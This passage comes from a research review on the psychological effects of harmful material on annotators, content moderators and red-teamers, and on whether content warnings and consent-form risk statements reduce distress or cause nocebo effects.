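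Both teams also chose people likely to cope. Sachschal and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of interpersonal trauma. Meister and colleagues excluded women who had ever experienced interpersonal violence and had a physician screen every volunteer. A team that posts a task on Mechanical Turk does no such screening, so its workers will include people these experiments excluded. The film experiments therefore show how healthy people react to extreme material, and a board should expect some annotators to react worse to it.

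Film researchers can also limit the harm by choosing milder material, which annotation teams often can't do. *Intrusive Memories of Trauma in the Laboratory* suggests using the mildest film that still produces some unwanted memories. A classifier for violent videos has to recognise the worst ones too, so someone may have to label those.

Most annotators read text, so an experiment with a novel is closer to their work than one with film. For *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* (2021), Kimble, Flack and colleagues recruited 355 students at four American universities. They assigned 319 students passages from Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye* that describe physical and sexual assault, and gave the other 36 a neutral passage from the same book. The experiment included the people the film researchers excluded. Of the students assigned the assault passages, 130 had been assaulted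 and 42 had enough symptoms for a provisional diagnosis of PTSD. All 319 could switch to the neutral passage, but only 14 did.

Students rated their distress from 0 to 10 straight after reading the assault passages and again about two days and two weeks later. Average ratings were between 5 and 6 at first, below 3 at the second rating and about 2 at the third. Students who had been assaulted were no more distressed than the others. Those with provisional PTSD were more distressed at all three points, but their PTSD symptoms were no worse after two weeks than before they read the passages.

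This is the best evidence here that reading an upsetting text does no lasting harm to most people, including most survivors. The evidence is weaker for people with PTSD, because only 24 students with a provisional diagnosis remained in the two-week comparison of symptoms. Nobody measured distress before the reading, so it is unclear whether a score of 2 means students had fully recovered.

The way Kimble and colleagues cleaned their data is a bigger problem. They removed 15 participants from the analysis of PTSD symptoms because their answers changed by an unusually large amount between surveys, for example from no symptoms to a score of 48, where 33 is enough for a provisional diagnosis. Many of the 15 had probably clicked through the online survey without reading it. But the same rule would remove a student whose symptoms really had risen sharply, which is the outcome a board most needs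 to know about.

Another 58 students, about 16 per cent, did not complete the final symptom questionnaire. They had reported about the same symptoms and emotional reactions on the first day as those who stayed, but those early answers can't show how they felt when they stopped responding.

The amount of material is another reason for an annotation team to be careful. The students in Kimble and colleagues' study read about 17 pages of a literary novel in one sitting, and the assaults were mostly not graphic. The 500-worker project would show each person 100 separate attacks, written by real people, with no story to give them meaning. Distress from one passage may fade in two days, but an annotator who gets a new batch every morning would see more attacks before then.

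### Hate speech

Hate speech may change how readers treat other people as well as how they feel. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* (2023) reports an experiment in which people who had read hate speech were less able to see things from another person's point of view. The effect appeared whichever group the other person belonged to, so it was not simply prejudice against the people under attack. The researchers call this an initial finding, and a review board should not assume that the effect lasts.

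*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a systematic review, reports that people who often see hate online tend to become desensitised and are less likely to step in, perhaps because they feel less for the victims. However, people who spend a lot of time on hateful sites may have been less sympathetic to begin with, and only an experiment that assigns people to see more or less hate can separate the two explanations.

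Munzert and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind and seem to have found the opposite. Participants became slightly less tolerant of offensive speech after rating eight hateful posts, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data.

The findings are compatible, because someone can condemn hate speech more firmly and still become worse at imagining how other people feel. Annotators judge the posts they read, as Munzert and colleagues' participants did, so that experiment matches their work more closely, at least for a handful of posts, but it is a poor guide to the effects of reading thousands. None of these findings shows how members of the group under attack feel several days later, which is probably what an ethics board would most like to know.

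Desensitisation would also damage the data, since an annotator who has stopped noticing mild insults will label them harmless. A team can check for this with little extra work by showing each worker the same ten posts at the beginning and end of the task. If a worker rates the posts as clearly less harmful the second time, their standards have shifted. The team couldn't tell from this test whether the worker had become desensitised or had gained a better sense of how bad the other posts are, but it would know when to stop relying on the ratings.

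### People who see it every day

Content moderators see harmful content for much longer than any experiment could ethically require. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed moderators at an international company in the entertainment industry. About three quarters had seen hate speech at work, and about a third had seen child sexual abuse material. The moderators answered ten questions about how they had felt in the past week, which gave each a distress score from 0 to 40. About 24 per cent had moderate to severe distress, and 34 per cent reached a score associated with clinical depression.

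This survey has a clear advantage over earlier ones because Spence and DeMarco know whom they asked. The company had about 200 moderators, and 160 replied. Thirty-nine of them were moderately to severely distressed. The rate for the whole company was therefore between about 20 per cent, if none of the 40 who did not reply were that distressed, and about 40 per cent, if all of them were.

Earlier surveys by the same group, which anyone could open through an anonymous link, found moderate to severe distress in 35 per cent of respondents. People hurt by the work have more reason to fill in such a survey, which may explain the higher figure. But the earlier respondents were also older, had done the job for more than twice as long on average, and lived mainly in Europe rather than Asia.

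Pendse and colleagues cite a much higher figure from a survey of 188 moderators, also led by Spence, in which 93.1 per cent had moderate to severe distress. This is hard to reconcile with the 35 per cent that Spence and DeMarco give for their group's earlier work. The higher figure may include people with mild distress, since about three quarters of the moderators in the 2025 survey scored above the healthy range. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to rely on the figures that Spence and DeMarco report themselves.

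None of these percentages shows how much of the distress comes from the content. The 2025 survey had no comparison group, and many people around 30 who work shifts, are poorly paid or have a difficult manager are distressed without seeing violent videos. Customer support staff would make a good comparison, because they often work for the same employers in similar conditions. Eighty-nine of the moderators had moved from customer support, and half of them said their wellbeing had since improved. The survey also missed people who had already quit, some of whom may have done so because of the content.

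Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, which gives some indication of the effect of content. The real difference could be anywhere from less than 1 point to more than 8. Moderators who saw such material weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often. If that pattern is real, harm rises when people have no time to recover between exposures, rather than growing steadily with each item. A team that needs 20 hours of labelling from each worker would then do better to spread the work over ten weeks than to fit it into one.

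But depression may also increase the exposure that moderators report. Spence and DeMarco asked moderators how often they saw content that they found distressing, and someone who is already depressed may find more of the same content distressing. To avoid this problem, researchers would need the company's records of what each person had reviewed.

Following people from the start of the job would help too. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, tracked 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that also employs the researchers. The moderators reviewed highly graphic material and attended resilience training during paid hours. The table shows their average scores at three points in time. Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms from other people's suffering, and compassion satisfaction is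 the satisfaction people get from helping others.

| Measure and possible range | After about 2 months | After about 8 months | After about 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 21.1 | 21.5 | 21.2 |
| Burnout (10–50) | 17.5 | 18.7 | 18.0 |
| Compassion satisfaction (10–50) | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.6 |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.5 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| Perceived stress (0–40) | 12.0 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
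| Number of moderators (except perceived stress) | 311 | 311 | 131 |

Secondary traumatic stress barely changed, and its average stayed in the range that users of the questionnaire regard as low. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and compassion satisfaction fell slightly. Perceived stress seems to have risen most, but TaskUs added that questionnaire later, so the three averages come from partly different people. When the researchers compared the same people over time, they found no significant change in perceived stress.

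These figures are more encouraging than Spence and DeMarco's, but they describe a selected group. TaskUs uses a psychological test to screen out applicants whom the job might harm. The first survey took place about two months into the job on average, so it would have missed any harm from the first weeks. Of the 311 moderators, 180 have no third set of scores. Some had joined too late, some may have ignored the survey, and some had probably left. The published averages imply that at eight months these 180 scored about 19.4 for burnout, compared with 17.7 for those who answered again. The fourteen-month scores therefore look a little better than they would if everyone had stayed.

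The study can't show whether the training helped, because every moderator was offered it. The researchers were also employees of the company, which gave them an interest in the outcome, although they had no role in running the training. TaskUs's own ethics board, chaired by an outside academic, exempted the study from review because it used existing data without names.

Clinicians see individual cases that survey averages can hide. In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (2024), Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, psychiatrists in Barcelona, describe a content moderator with PTSD. A single case can't show how common the disorder is among moderators, but it shows that a clinician can consider the work a plausible cause.

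### From moderators to annotators

The evidence on annotators is mostly anecdotal, such as the nightmares at the Linguistic Data Consortium and the worker who blamed a task for PTSD. How well the surveys of moderators apply to annotators depends on the job. The four temporary workers on *Directed Social Regard* did the job for weeks, so they were fairly similar to moderators. Someone who rates 100 posts in an hour and never does it again is more like one of Kimble and colleagues' students.

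Many crowdworkers are somewhere in between, and perhaps nobody knows where. Suppose five research teams each post a one-hour hate speech task in the same week. Each team's board reasonably judges the risk of one hour's exposure to be small. But a worker who takes all five could see hateful material every working day, the pattern associated with higher distress in Spence and DeMarco's survey. Only the platform could notice this, because only it has a record of all the tasks a worker has completed.

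Annotators also lack some of the protection that moderators have. TaskUs screened its moderators, discussed what the work involved before hiring them and paid them to attend training. Figures from a company that provides such support may understate the harm to crowdworkers who get none. But crowdworkers can usually stop without resigning from a job, so those most upset by the material may leave sooner.

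### Red-teamers

Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming is more dangerous than moderation because red-teamers help to produce the harmful output. They partly base this on studies of American veterans, in which those who had killed someone had more PTSD symptoms than others, even after researchers allowed for how much violence they had seen. By analogy, pretending to do harm might be worse for a red-teamer than reading about it is for a moderator.

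The analogy is weak at its most important point, because red-teamers know they are not killing anyone. Evidence from red-teamers themselves is more relevant, but there is little of it. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which red-teamers reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and a constant sense of alarm. They also quote Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the *Boston Globe* in 2024 that the work "takes a deep emotional toll". These accounts are good evidence that some red-teamers suffer, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because people who have suffered are more likely to write about it or agree to an interview.

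An early attempt to measure wellbeing had more positive results. For a 2022 paper, the AI company Anthropic hired several hundred crowdworkers and, according to Gillespie and colleagues, told them to "make the AI behave badly". The workers also judged how harmful the replies were. Anthropic asked them about their wellbeing, and Pendse and colleagues report that they felt positive about the task. That result is now mainly of historical interest because the workers were typing to a chatbot. By early 2024, OpenAI was using red-teamers to test a system that generates video, and the film experiments suggest that violent footage can keep returning to people's minds for days.

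The difference between the 2022 crowdworkers and the people in the interviews may also come from the job. A crowdworker can enjoy trying to trick a chatbot for an afternoon, and one who dislikes it can do another task. A full-time red-teamer may have to play a child abuser or a white supremacist week after week, and confidentiality rules may prevent them from talking about it.

Researchers could test whether provoking harmful output is worse for people than reading it. They could randomly assign volunteers to pairs in which one person tries to provoke the model and the other only reads the resulting conversation. Both would see the same words, so if those who provoked the model felt worse a day and a week later, their role would be the cause. The researchers would have to measure everyone's mood beforehand and try to follow up with people who stopped early. They could keep the material fairly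 mild because they would only be comparing the two roles.

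## Do content warnings work? Experiments

A content warning could lower distress by giving people time to prepare, or let them avoid material they would rather not see. It could also respect their choice by telling them what they are agreeing to, even if it doesn't change how they feel or act. Psychologists have tested the effects on distress and avoidance in many experiments, mostly with what universities and social media platforms call trigger warnings. Whether a warning respects people's choice is partly a moral question, so experiments can answer only part of it.

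### Distress before and after

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled 12 research reports, the oldest from 2018. In most of the studies, researchers randomly assigned people to receive a warning or no warning and measured their reactions within a single session. The table shows the average difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

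| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoidance | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding of the material | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The study counts come from *Caution*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science (APS). The effect sizes come from a 2022 version of the analysis, which Life in Mind, an Australian mental health website, summarised in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*.

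Warnings made people more anxious while they waited to see the material. If anxiety scores follow a bell curve, the average warned person was more anxious than about two thirds of unwarned people. After people had seen the material, the warning made almost no difference to how they felt. This estimate is fairly precise, since its interval extends no further than 0.10 from zero, half the size that Paing and colleagues treated as too small to matter.

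The pooled studies included the people whom warnings are meant to help. The researchers who did the meta-analysis report in Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings* that it covered more than 7,000 participants, and that 142 of its 144 results came from samples that included trauma survivors. An average over a mixed sample could still hide a benefit to survivors, but according to *A nervous wait* (2023), the meta-analysis also found no benefit for people with a history of trauma and probable PTSD.

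The meta-analysis applies to some AI studies better than others. The Mental Elf's critical review, *Trigger warnings*, explains that the meta-analysis counted a notice as a trigger warning only if it told people that the material might stir up memories or emotions connected with their past, and excluded general notices such as film age ratings. Many annotators see only a line saying that a task contains offensive language, which might not have qualified. Most participants were also Western adults who saw a warning once, so the results provide little evidence about how warnings affect someone who sees one every morning for eight weeks.

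*A nervous wait* is closer to annotation because its participants were paid workers on Mechanical Turk. They looked at an imitation Instagram feed with the platform's sensitive-content screens, which blur a picture and put a warning over it. In one experiment, 203 workers saw 40 neutral or pleasant pictures and 20 screens, for five seconds each. The screens had Instagram's blur and warning for about half of the workers and were plain grey for the others, and nobody could look underneath. Anxiety rose by 0.39 standard deviations among the workers who saw warnings and hardly changed among the others.

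The workers who saw grey screens might have been less likely to suspect that something unpleasant was hidden, so the researchers compared only those in each group who believed that the screens covered unpleasant pictures. The warned workers still became more anxious, by about 1.3 points on a scale from 6 to 24, while the anxiety of those who saw grey screens did not change. Seeing the blur and the warning seems to raise anxiety more than suspicion alone.

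Another experiment tested whether this anxiety made the pictures easier to bear. All 220 workers saw 20 unpleasant pictures, and half of the workers saw a warning screen before each picture. Anxiety rose sharply in both groups, by about the same amount. Negative mood rose slightly more in the warned group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants in the unwarned groups of such experiments may already know roughly what is coming. Kimble and colleagues point out that the consent form for their study of a novel itself acted as a warning. If this is true of the other studies, the experiments mostly show the effect of adding a second warning to a consent form. For an AI team deciding whether to repeat the warning just before the first post, the evidence suggests that repeating it won't reduce distress. The experiments provide weaker evidence about people who have had no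 warning at all.

Warnings probably fail to soothe people partly because they don't tell people what to do. According to the meta-analysis, as quoted by APS, warnings typically describe the distress people may feel without explaining how to reduce it. In a study that Heterodox Academy describes, people said what came to mind when they saw a warning related to their own worst experience, and most mentioned no helpful way of coping. *A nervous wait* cites another experiment in which people seemed to spend less time on the first warning screens than on neutral ones, which is evidence against the idea that they were using the time to prepare.

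The same results are relevant to task designers' worry that a warning might influence workers' answers. After seeing the material, people had almost the same emotional reactions to it and understanding of it whether or not they had been warned. But the pooled studies did not measure how hateful people rated a post, which is different from how upset they felt. A team could easily test this by giving half its annotators a detailed warning and half a brief one, then comparing their ratings of the same posts.

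### Who looks and who looks away

Warnings might still be useful if they let people avoid the material. Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi (2022), in *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, tested this in two studies of Instagram's blurred screens. Between 80 and 85 per cent of participants said they would want to uncover the picture or, when they had the choice, did so. People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely to leave it covered.

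A single picture is a weak test because people may look once and then learn to stop. In *To look or not to look*, Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024) therefore placed several screened pictures among neutral and pleasant ones. Most participants uncovered the first screened picture, and many went on to uncover more. In *A nervous wait*, from the same research programme, 263 workers clicked through a feed for up to five minutes and uncovered 71 per cent of the screened pictures on average. Just over half uncovered every one they came to, and about 5 per cent uncovered none.

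The screens still reduced exposure, because these workers left 29 per cent of the unpleasant pictures covered, and without a screen they would have seen every picture they scrolled to. If annotators did the same, each would read 71 of every 100 hateful posts. Part of the reduction probably comes from having to click to see the picture, rather than from the words of the warning. Researchers have also tried blurring to lighten moderation work, where the moderator still has to judge the blurred content.

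To isolate a warning's effect, researchers need a comparison group that has the same choice without the warning. The meta-analysis pooled five studies and found that warnings had little or no effect on avoidance. In one experiment described in BPS's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023), people choosing between articles were more likely to pick those with warnings, which psychologists call the "forbidden fruit" effect. If this effect also applied to task listings, it would be a problem for review boards, because a warning would attract some of the people it was supposed to protect.

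All these people knew they were in an experiment. Victoria Bridgland and two colleagues looked at daily life by having 261 people aged 17 to 25 keep a diary of their social media use for seven days. *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* (Dolan, 2025) reports that nearly half of them saw at least one warning, and that those who did saw about four on average. Around 11 per cent said they always avoided the content, and more than a third said they always looked. More than half gave curiosity as their main reason for looking.

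*Curiosity killed the trigger warning*, Flinders University's press release about the diary study, puts the result more strongly, saying that nearly 90 per cent of young people who saw a warning still chose to view the content. That figure appears to count everyone except the 11 per cent who always avoided the content, so it includes people who looked at some posts and skipped others. The diary study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many more people would have looked without a warning. Participants may also have forgotten warnings they scrolled straight past, which would make avoidance look rarer than it was.

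People with trauma histories did not avoid warned content more than others did. In the diary study, neither past trauma nor symptoms of PTSD, depression or anxiety predicted who looked away. This is weak evidence on its own, because only about 14 people (11 per cent of those who saw a warning) looked away, too few to reveal a modest difference. But the screen experiments had consistent results, and so did a study by Kimble and colleagues, in which students could switch from passages about assault to a neutral one. Four of the 130 students who had been through an assault switched, compared with 10 of the other 189. Only one of the 42 students with provisional PTSD switched.

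Few of the 14 students who switched passages did so to protect themselves. The most common reason was that the other passage seemed more interesting, and only two students said they were afraid of being triggered. The study made avoidance easy, since the warning was clear, switching carried no penalty, and nobody could tell who had switched.

Some clinicians would say it is good that survivors don't look away. Heterodox Academy argues that avoiding reminders makes PTSD worse and that treatment encourages patients to confront them. That is a reason not to advise survivors to avoid every reminder, but it doesn't mean that reading hateful posts is good for them. *A nervous wait* notes that exposure therapy requires long, sustained contact with the feared thing and guidance from a therapist. An annotator who reads a new threat every half minute, alone at home, gets neither the sustained contact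 nor the guidance.

Avoidance may also be the wrong measure of success. *Trigger warnings in medical student education*, a literature review, describes a view that warnings help students attend sessions on distressing topics by letting them prepare. On that view, a survivor who reads the warning and carries on has used it as intended. The evidence on distress weakens this defence, because people who had the chance to prepare felt no better afterwards.

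### Descriptions, wording and instructions

Most of these warnings give little detail about the content they cover. Around 2020, Instagram warned that a photo "may contain graphic or violent content", which could mean a road accident, a dead animal or a beating. If people look because they want to know what the picture shows, a description might satisfy their curiosity without exposing them to the image.

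In a questionnaire reported in Simister's doctoral thesis, *Beyond the blur* (2024), participants endorsed wanting information more strongly than any other reason for uncovering a picture. Simister tested this by varying how much the warning screens revealed. Participants uncovered screens least often when the screens described the content and most often when they carried Instagram's usual wording. This is the best evidence here that a warning can help people avoid material, and it suggests that ordinary warnings fail to do so partly because they are vague.

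Describing the content behind a warning screen could itself upset people. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) tested this in two experiments. The first compared screens with no description, a brief one and a detailed one. Anxiety rose by similar amounts with no description and with a brief one, but more with a detailed one. In the second experiment, each participant saw one screen, with or without a brief description, and could choose to uncover the content. Most did, and those who looked were about equally distressed in both groups. This comparison is not quite fair, because a description may change who decides to look. If it deterred the people who would have been most distressed, those who looked would seem less distressed even if the description had not helped them.

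The finding on detailed descriptions seems to conflict with an experiment by Hannah Willems and colleagues. Setionago (2026), in *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response*, reports that they randomly assigned 143 healthy adults to one of three notices before a 12-minute film of physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident:

- a detailed warning that described the violence and mentioned possible reactions, such as anxiety and intrusive memories;
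- a general warning that the film might be distressing;
- an age restriction only.

For three days afterwards, participants recorded every unwanted memory of the film. Those who had read the general warning had significantly more of these memories than those who had read the detailed one, and felt less able to cope with them. The wording did not affect anxiety before or after the film, and overall distress did not differ significantly between the groups. Willems and colleagues suggest that a vague warning signals a threat without identifying it, so people stay alert for it and the film comes back to mind more easily.

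The results may conflict because "detailed" meant different things in different studies. In the Instagram experiments, a detailed description told people more about one picture. Willems and colleagues gave one warning before a whole film and added what people might feel afterwards. Their kind of warning is closer to what a consent form for annotation needs, since nobody can describe 100 posts individually before someone agrees to read them.

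The main finding is that a vague warning did harm, because people who saw only the age restriction did not have the extra memories. The result doesn't show that a detailed warning protects anyone. Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues (2026) summarised two studies in *How to Design a Trigger Warning*, presented at a conference in May, and concluded that warnings are "most beneficial" when they name the content and the likely reactions. But with about 48 people in each group and several outcomes to compare, one significant difference could be due to chance. Earlier research had found similar results for vague and specific warnings, so the researchers who did the meta-analysis predicted, writing for Heterodox Academy, that rewording would not help.

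Even so, a team has little reason to prefer vague wording. A brief, specific warning is no harder to write, did no measurable harm in any of these experiments, and gives people the information they need. In a task listing, a team could write "The posts include insults and death threats against Muslims and gay people" rather than "Some content may be sensitive," which would leave a worker unsure what the posts contain.

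Better wording gives people more information about the material but doesn't help them cope with it. *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025) describes two studies that added advice to the screen. In the first, participants practised distraction (thinking about something else) and reappraisal (thinking about a picture in a less upsetting way). They then saw unpleasant pictures, each after a screen with instructions to distract themselves, instructions to reappraise the picture or no instructions. Every participant saw all three kinds of screen, so differences between people could not explain the results. They reported less distress after either instruction than after none. In the second study, researchers randomly assigned people to get distraction instructions or none, and those with instructions again reported less distress.

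These are the only warnings described here that clearly made the material easier to bear. They also qualify Bridgland's statement to Dolan in October 2025 that various attempts to improve warnings had failed. The main doubt is that participants rated their own distress straight after being told how to reduce it, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A diary kept over the following week, like the one Willems and colleagues used, would show whether the benefit lasts.

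Distraction is a poor fit for annotation, because annotators can't judge a post while thinking about something else. Reappraisal looks more promising. A worker could treat a threat as a specimen to classify, or remember that a correct label may keep someone else from seeing it. This still needs testing, because plausible techniques can fail. In *No evidence of protection* (2026), a simulation of content moderation with 202 Mechanical Turk workers, picturing bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen did not reduce harm.

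### When looking away costs money

An annotator who skips a post may lose pay, and one who quits may lose the whole fee, whereas an Instagram user who leaves a picture covered only misses seeing it. The experiments provide little evidence about how the risk of losing pay affects people's choices, even though many participants were paid. The 263 workers who clicked through the imitation feed, for example, earned $2.50 however many pictures they uncovered.

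Paid participants may also believe that they have to look. For that experiment, the researchers recruited 300 workers and excluded 34 who said they had uncovered screens because they thought the task required it. That made sense in a study of how people use Instagram, but those 34 are the most informative participants for anyone planning paid research, because they didn't realise they had a free choice. At the same rate, about 57 of the 500 workers in the hate speech project would have thought they had to look.

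Kimble and colleagues think students in their study may have read the assault passages simply because a researcher had asked them to. Bridgland told Dolan that taking part in a lab study is "inherently coercive", which is one reason she turned to diaries. The diary study found the same pattern without that pressure, so obedience can't fully explain why people look. But in paid work, obedience and money could both be reasons to look, in addition to curiosity.

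A low rate of skipping is therefore only weak evidence that annotators find the work tolerable. Annotators who skip 2 posts in 100 may instead be afraid of losing pay. A team could test this by telling a random half of them that it will pay for skipped posts. If that half skips 10 posts in 100, the other half is probably reading about 8 in every 100 posts that they would rather avoid.

Curiosity is likely to matter less as a task goes on. The people in these experiments saw blurred pictures for a few minutes, and those in the diary study who saw any warnings saw about four in a week. By the fiftieth hateful post, an annotator has a good idea of what the next will be like and little reason to be curious about it. The figure of 80 to 85 per cent therefore poorly predicts how many annotators would view the next post if they could skip it without penalty.

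The timing of the warning may matter more than any of this. If a listing on Mechanical Turk mentions death threats, a worker can skip it and do something else, but if the warning appears halfway through a task that pays only on completion, a worker who stops goes unpaid for the work already done. Platforms that make warnings compulsory, as Prolific does, can ensure that workers see them before accepting a task.

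Hardly any of the experiments measured whether warnings deter people from signing up, because they counted only people who had already agreed to take part. Warnings may therefore keep more people away from paid studies than these experiments suggest. To measure this, a team could show 1,000 eligible workers either a general or a specific listing, both accurate, and count how many in each group accept.

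### Consent without comfort

People who defend warnings can accept nearly all of this evidence. They argue that warnings are meant to inform, and that people are entitled to the information even if it doesn't soothe them. BPS concludes that many people will find warnings helpful in making an informed decision about what they see, and that abandoning them completely would be uncalled for. Defenders cited in The Mental Elf say warnings give people a sense of agency and let them make an active choice.

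Critics of content warnings mostly do not oppose using them. Bridgland told Dolan that her team does not want to ban warnings, and according to APS she uses them in her own classes, where she tells students that the warnings won't change how they feel. Life in Mind quotes the meta-analysis as concluding that trigger warnings "should not be used as a mental health tool". Warnings can still be worth giving even if they don't reduce distress, just as a doctor should tell a patient that an injection will hurt.

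The defence is stronger in research than on social media because participants have agreed to do something for a researcher, and the rules on consent entitle them to hear about foreseeable discomfort before they take part. No finding about average distress removes that duty, and the low rate of avoidance doesn't remove it either, because the few who would decline are also entitled to the information.

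Warnings make people anxious beforehand, but the anxiety seems modest and brief. BPS reports that Bridgland, Jones and Bellet saw it as evidence that participants were not simply ignoring the warnings. The Mental Elf suggests that it may sometimes serve a purpose, and unease at the thought of reading death threats is relevant to someone deciding whether to accept a task. The case for warnings would be weaker if they caused lasting harm. The main hint of that here is the extra memories after Willems and colleagues' vague warning, and they are a reason to make warnings specific rather than to withhold them. Risk statements in consent forms raise a related worry, that describing a symptom may help to cause it.

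Experiments have so far found little evidence that warnings make people feel respected. Participants in Willems and colleagues' experiment reported a strong sense of respect and autonomy, but so did the group that saw only an age restriction, so the result can't be attributed to the warnings. In *Sending Signals*, Pratt, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 738 American undergraduates to watch videos of instructors giving a short lecture on trauma, some of which began with a trigger warning. According to Open Forum's *Safe spaces and trigger warnings* (2025), the warnings did not make the instructors seem more trustworthy or caring, whereas messages describing the class as a safe space had a clear positive effect.

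People nevertheless say they want warnings. German students surveyed in *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) favoured them, although the students' beliefs about their effects did not match the experiments very well. A team that uses warnings because people want them should correct mistaken beliefs about what they do, because a worker who expects a warning to make the posts less upsetting may accept a task they would otherwise refuse.

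Participants may also feel respected when they haven't been. Someone who signs up for a "survey about computer systems" may feel well treated until the first racist post appears. Consent depends on whether people knew what they were agreeing to and could have said no. So a vague warning isn't enough, even if everyone likes it, and a specific one isn't enough if workers believe they will lose their pay unless they look at everything.

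A review board should therefore count a warning towards consent but not towards reducing risk. If the 500-worker team expects its posts to upset 25 people badly, it should still expect about 25 after adding a warning, unless some of those people read it and decline. The board can also ask for evidence that workers understood the warning. Before the first post, the team could ask each worker what kind of content the task contains and what happens to their pay if they skip a post, and show the warning again to anyone who answers wrongly.

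## Do risk statements in consent forms cause harm? Experiments

Telling patients that a drug may cause nausea can make some of them feel sick. This is a nocebo effect, in which people suffer a bad outcome because they expect it. Similarly, workers who read in a consent form that hateful posts may cause anxiety or unwanted memories might expect these reactions, watch for them and then have them. Such a risk statement suggests harm more directly than most of the warnings in the previous section, which described only the material.

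### Howick's argument

*Unethical informed consent caused by overlooking poorly measured nocebo effects* (Howick, 2020) retells the case of a man who swallowed 29 capsules from an antidepressant trial and collapsed with very low blood pressure. A doctor from the trial then found that the capsules were placebos. Within 15 minutes of the man hearing this, his blood pressure returned to normal.

The case shows how strong a nocebo effect can be, but not how common such effects are. Many people who take a placebo report a headache, but some would have had one anyway. Howick therefore wants trials to include a group that gets no treatment. When he and his colleagues made that comparison across many trials, the rate of adverse events was 6.51 per cent in placebo groups and 4.25 per cent in untreated groups, so nocebo effects accounted for only about a third of the placebo groups' rate. Similarly,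 to find out whether its risk statement upsets annotators, a team needs a second group who see the same posts without reading about possible reactions.

Howick argues that writers on consent have concentrated on autonomy, the patient's right to decide, and neglected the duty to avoid harm. He wants doctors and researchers to weigh the harm of disclosing a risk against the loss of autonomy from withholding it, before anyone insists that patients must hear every risk. He adds that forcing the information on people who don't want it also violates their autonomy. In trials he has worked on, patient representatives suggested less frightening wording, and the ethics committee usually rejected most of it.

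Howick's boldest example is less persuasive. A doctor once prescribed him a painkiller for a rib injury without mentioning its listed side effects, which include fatal heart attacks. Howick had no side effects, won a rowing race a week later and believes it would have been unethical to tell him. But the doctor couldn't have known that he would have no side effects. The case for not disclosing risks is weaker still in annotation. A patient who refuses a useful drug out of fear loses the benefit of treatment, whereas a worker who turns down the hate speech task loses $6 and avoids the posts.

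A change of wording is easier to defend. Howick describes an experiment in which 203 healthy volunteers took a placebo pill. Some read a leaflet saying that side effects were common and would affect 1 person in 10. Others read that side effects were uncommon and that 90 per cent of people would not be affected. The second group reported fewer side effects (40 against 55). Both leaflets gave the same odds, although the words "common" and "uncommon" also suggested how to interpret them. If a pilot for the hate speech project found that 5 workers in 100 were badly upset, the form could give that number and add that the other 95 were not. Gentler wording should still be specific, because in the experiment Setionago reported, a vague notice before a film did worse than a detailed one.

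### Few experiments and mixed results

*Is trauma research risky?* (Stirling, 2024), a doctoral thesis in psychology, includes a review of experiments that tested whether risk information given at the moment of consent changes people's expectations or causes harm. A search in August 2021 found 4,023 records, but only nine reports had tested this. Five were about medical outcomes and four about psychological ones.

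The best-known medical study followed 555 patients with unstable angina, a heart condition. Some consent forms mentioned minor stomach trouble and others did not. Patients whose forms mentioned it reported it more often, and Howick says that six times as many left the trial because of it. But the form depended on which hospital a patient attended, so other differences between the hospitals could explain the result.

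The psychological experiments have different weaknesses. In one from 1997, 96 students were told either that a film clip was violent or that the violence had been cut. Those who expected violence were more distressed, but there was no comparison group that heard neither message, so the reassurance may have calmed one group without the warning upsetting the other. In another, 120 adults read a harsh or a mild account of the risks before answering questions about trauma. Those who read the harsh version reported more symptoms of depression and PTSD on questionnaires, but not in interviews. Stirling points out that the blunt language may have made people more comfortable reporting symptoms they already had, in which case the form would have made their answers more accurate without harming them.

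A third experiment suggests that averages can obscure effects on a susceptible minority. Before hypnosis, 257 students read that either very few, a fifth or half of earlier participants had suffered mild aftereffects. Reading the highest figure led to more reports of negative effects only among students who were easy to hypnotise.

*A Study of the Impact of Informed Consent Procedures on Participant Responses* (2017), which is not among the nine, divided 145 students into five groups with different consent procedures for a survey about trauma. The groups did not differ in the symptoms they reported or in how they felt about taking part. But with about 29 students in each group, a comparison between two groups would reliably detect only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation or larger. The study could therefore have missed a much smaller harm from a risk statement that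 would still matter to a review board.

### Stirling's three experiments

Stirling then ran three larger experiments online. In the first two, Mechanical Turk workers believed they were about to watch a traumatic film. The session ended before any film began, so Stirling could measure what they expected without exposing anyone to violence.

In the first experiment, 200 workers each read and heard one of two risk statements. One said they might feel distressed, have distressing memories over the following week and find it hard to sleep. The other said the risk was negligible. Both groups expected about the same amount of distress. The group told the risk was negligible was slightly more anxious, perhaps because they knew less about what was coming, but this difference did not recur in the second experiment.

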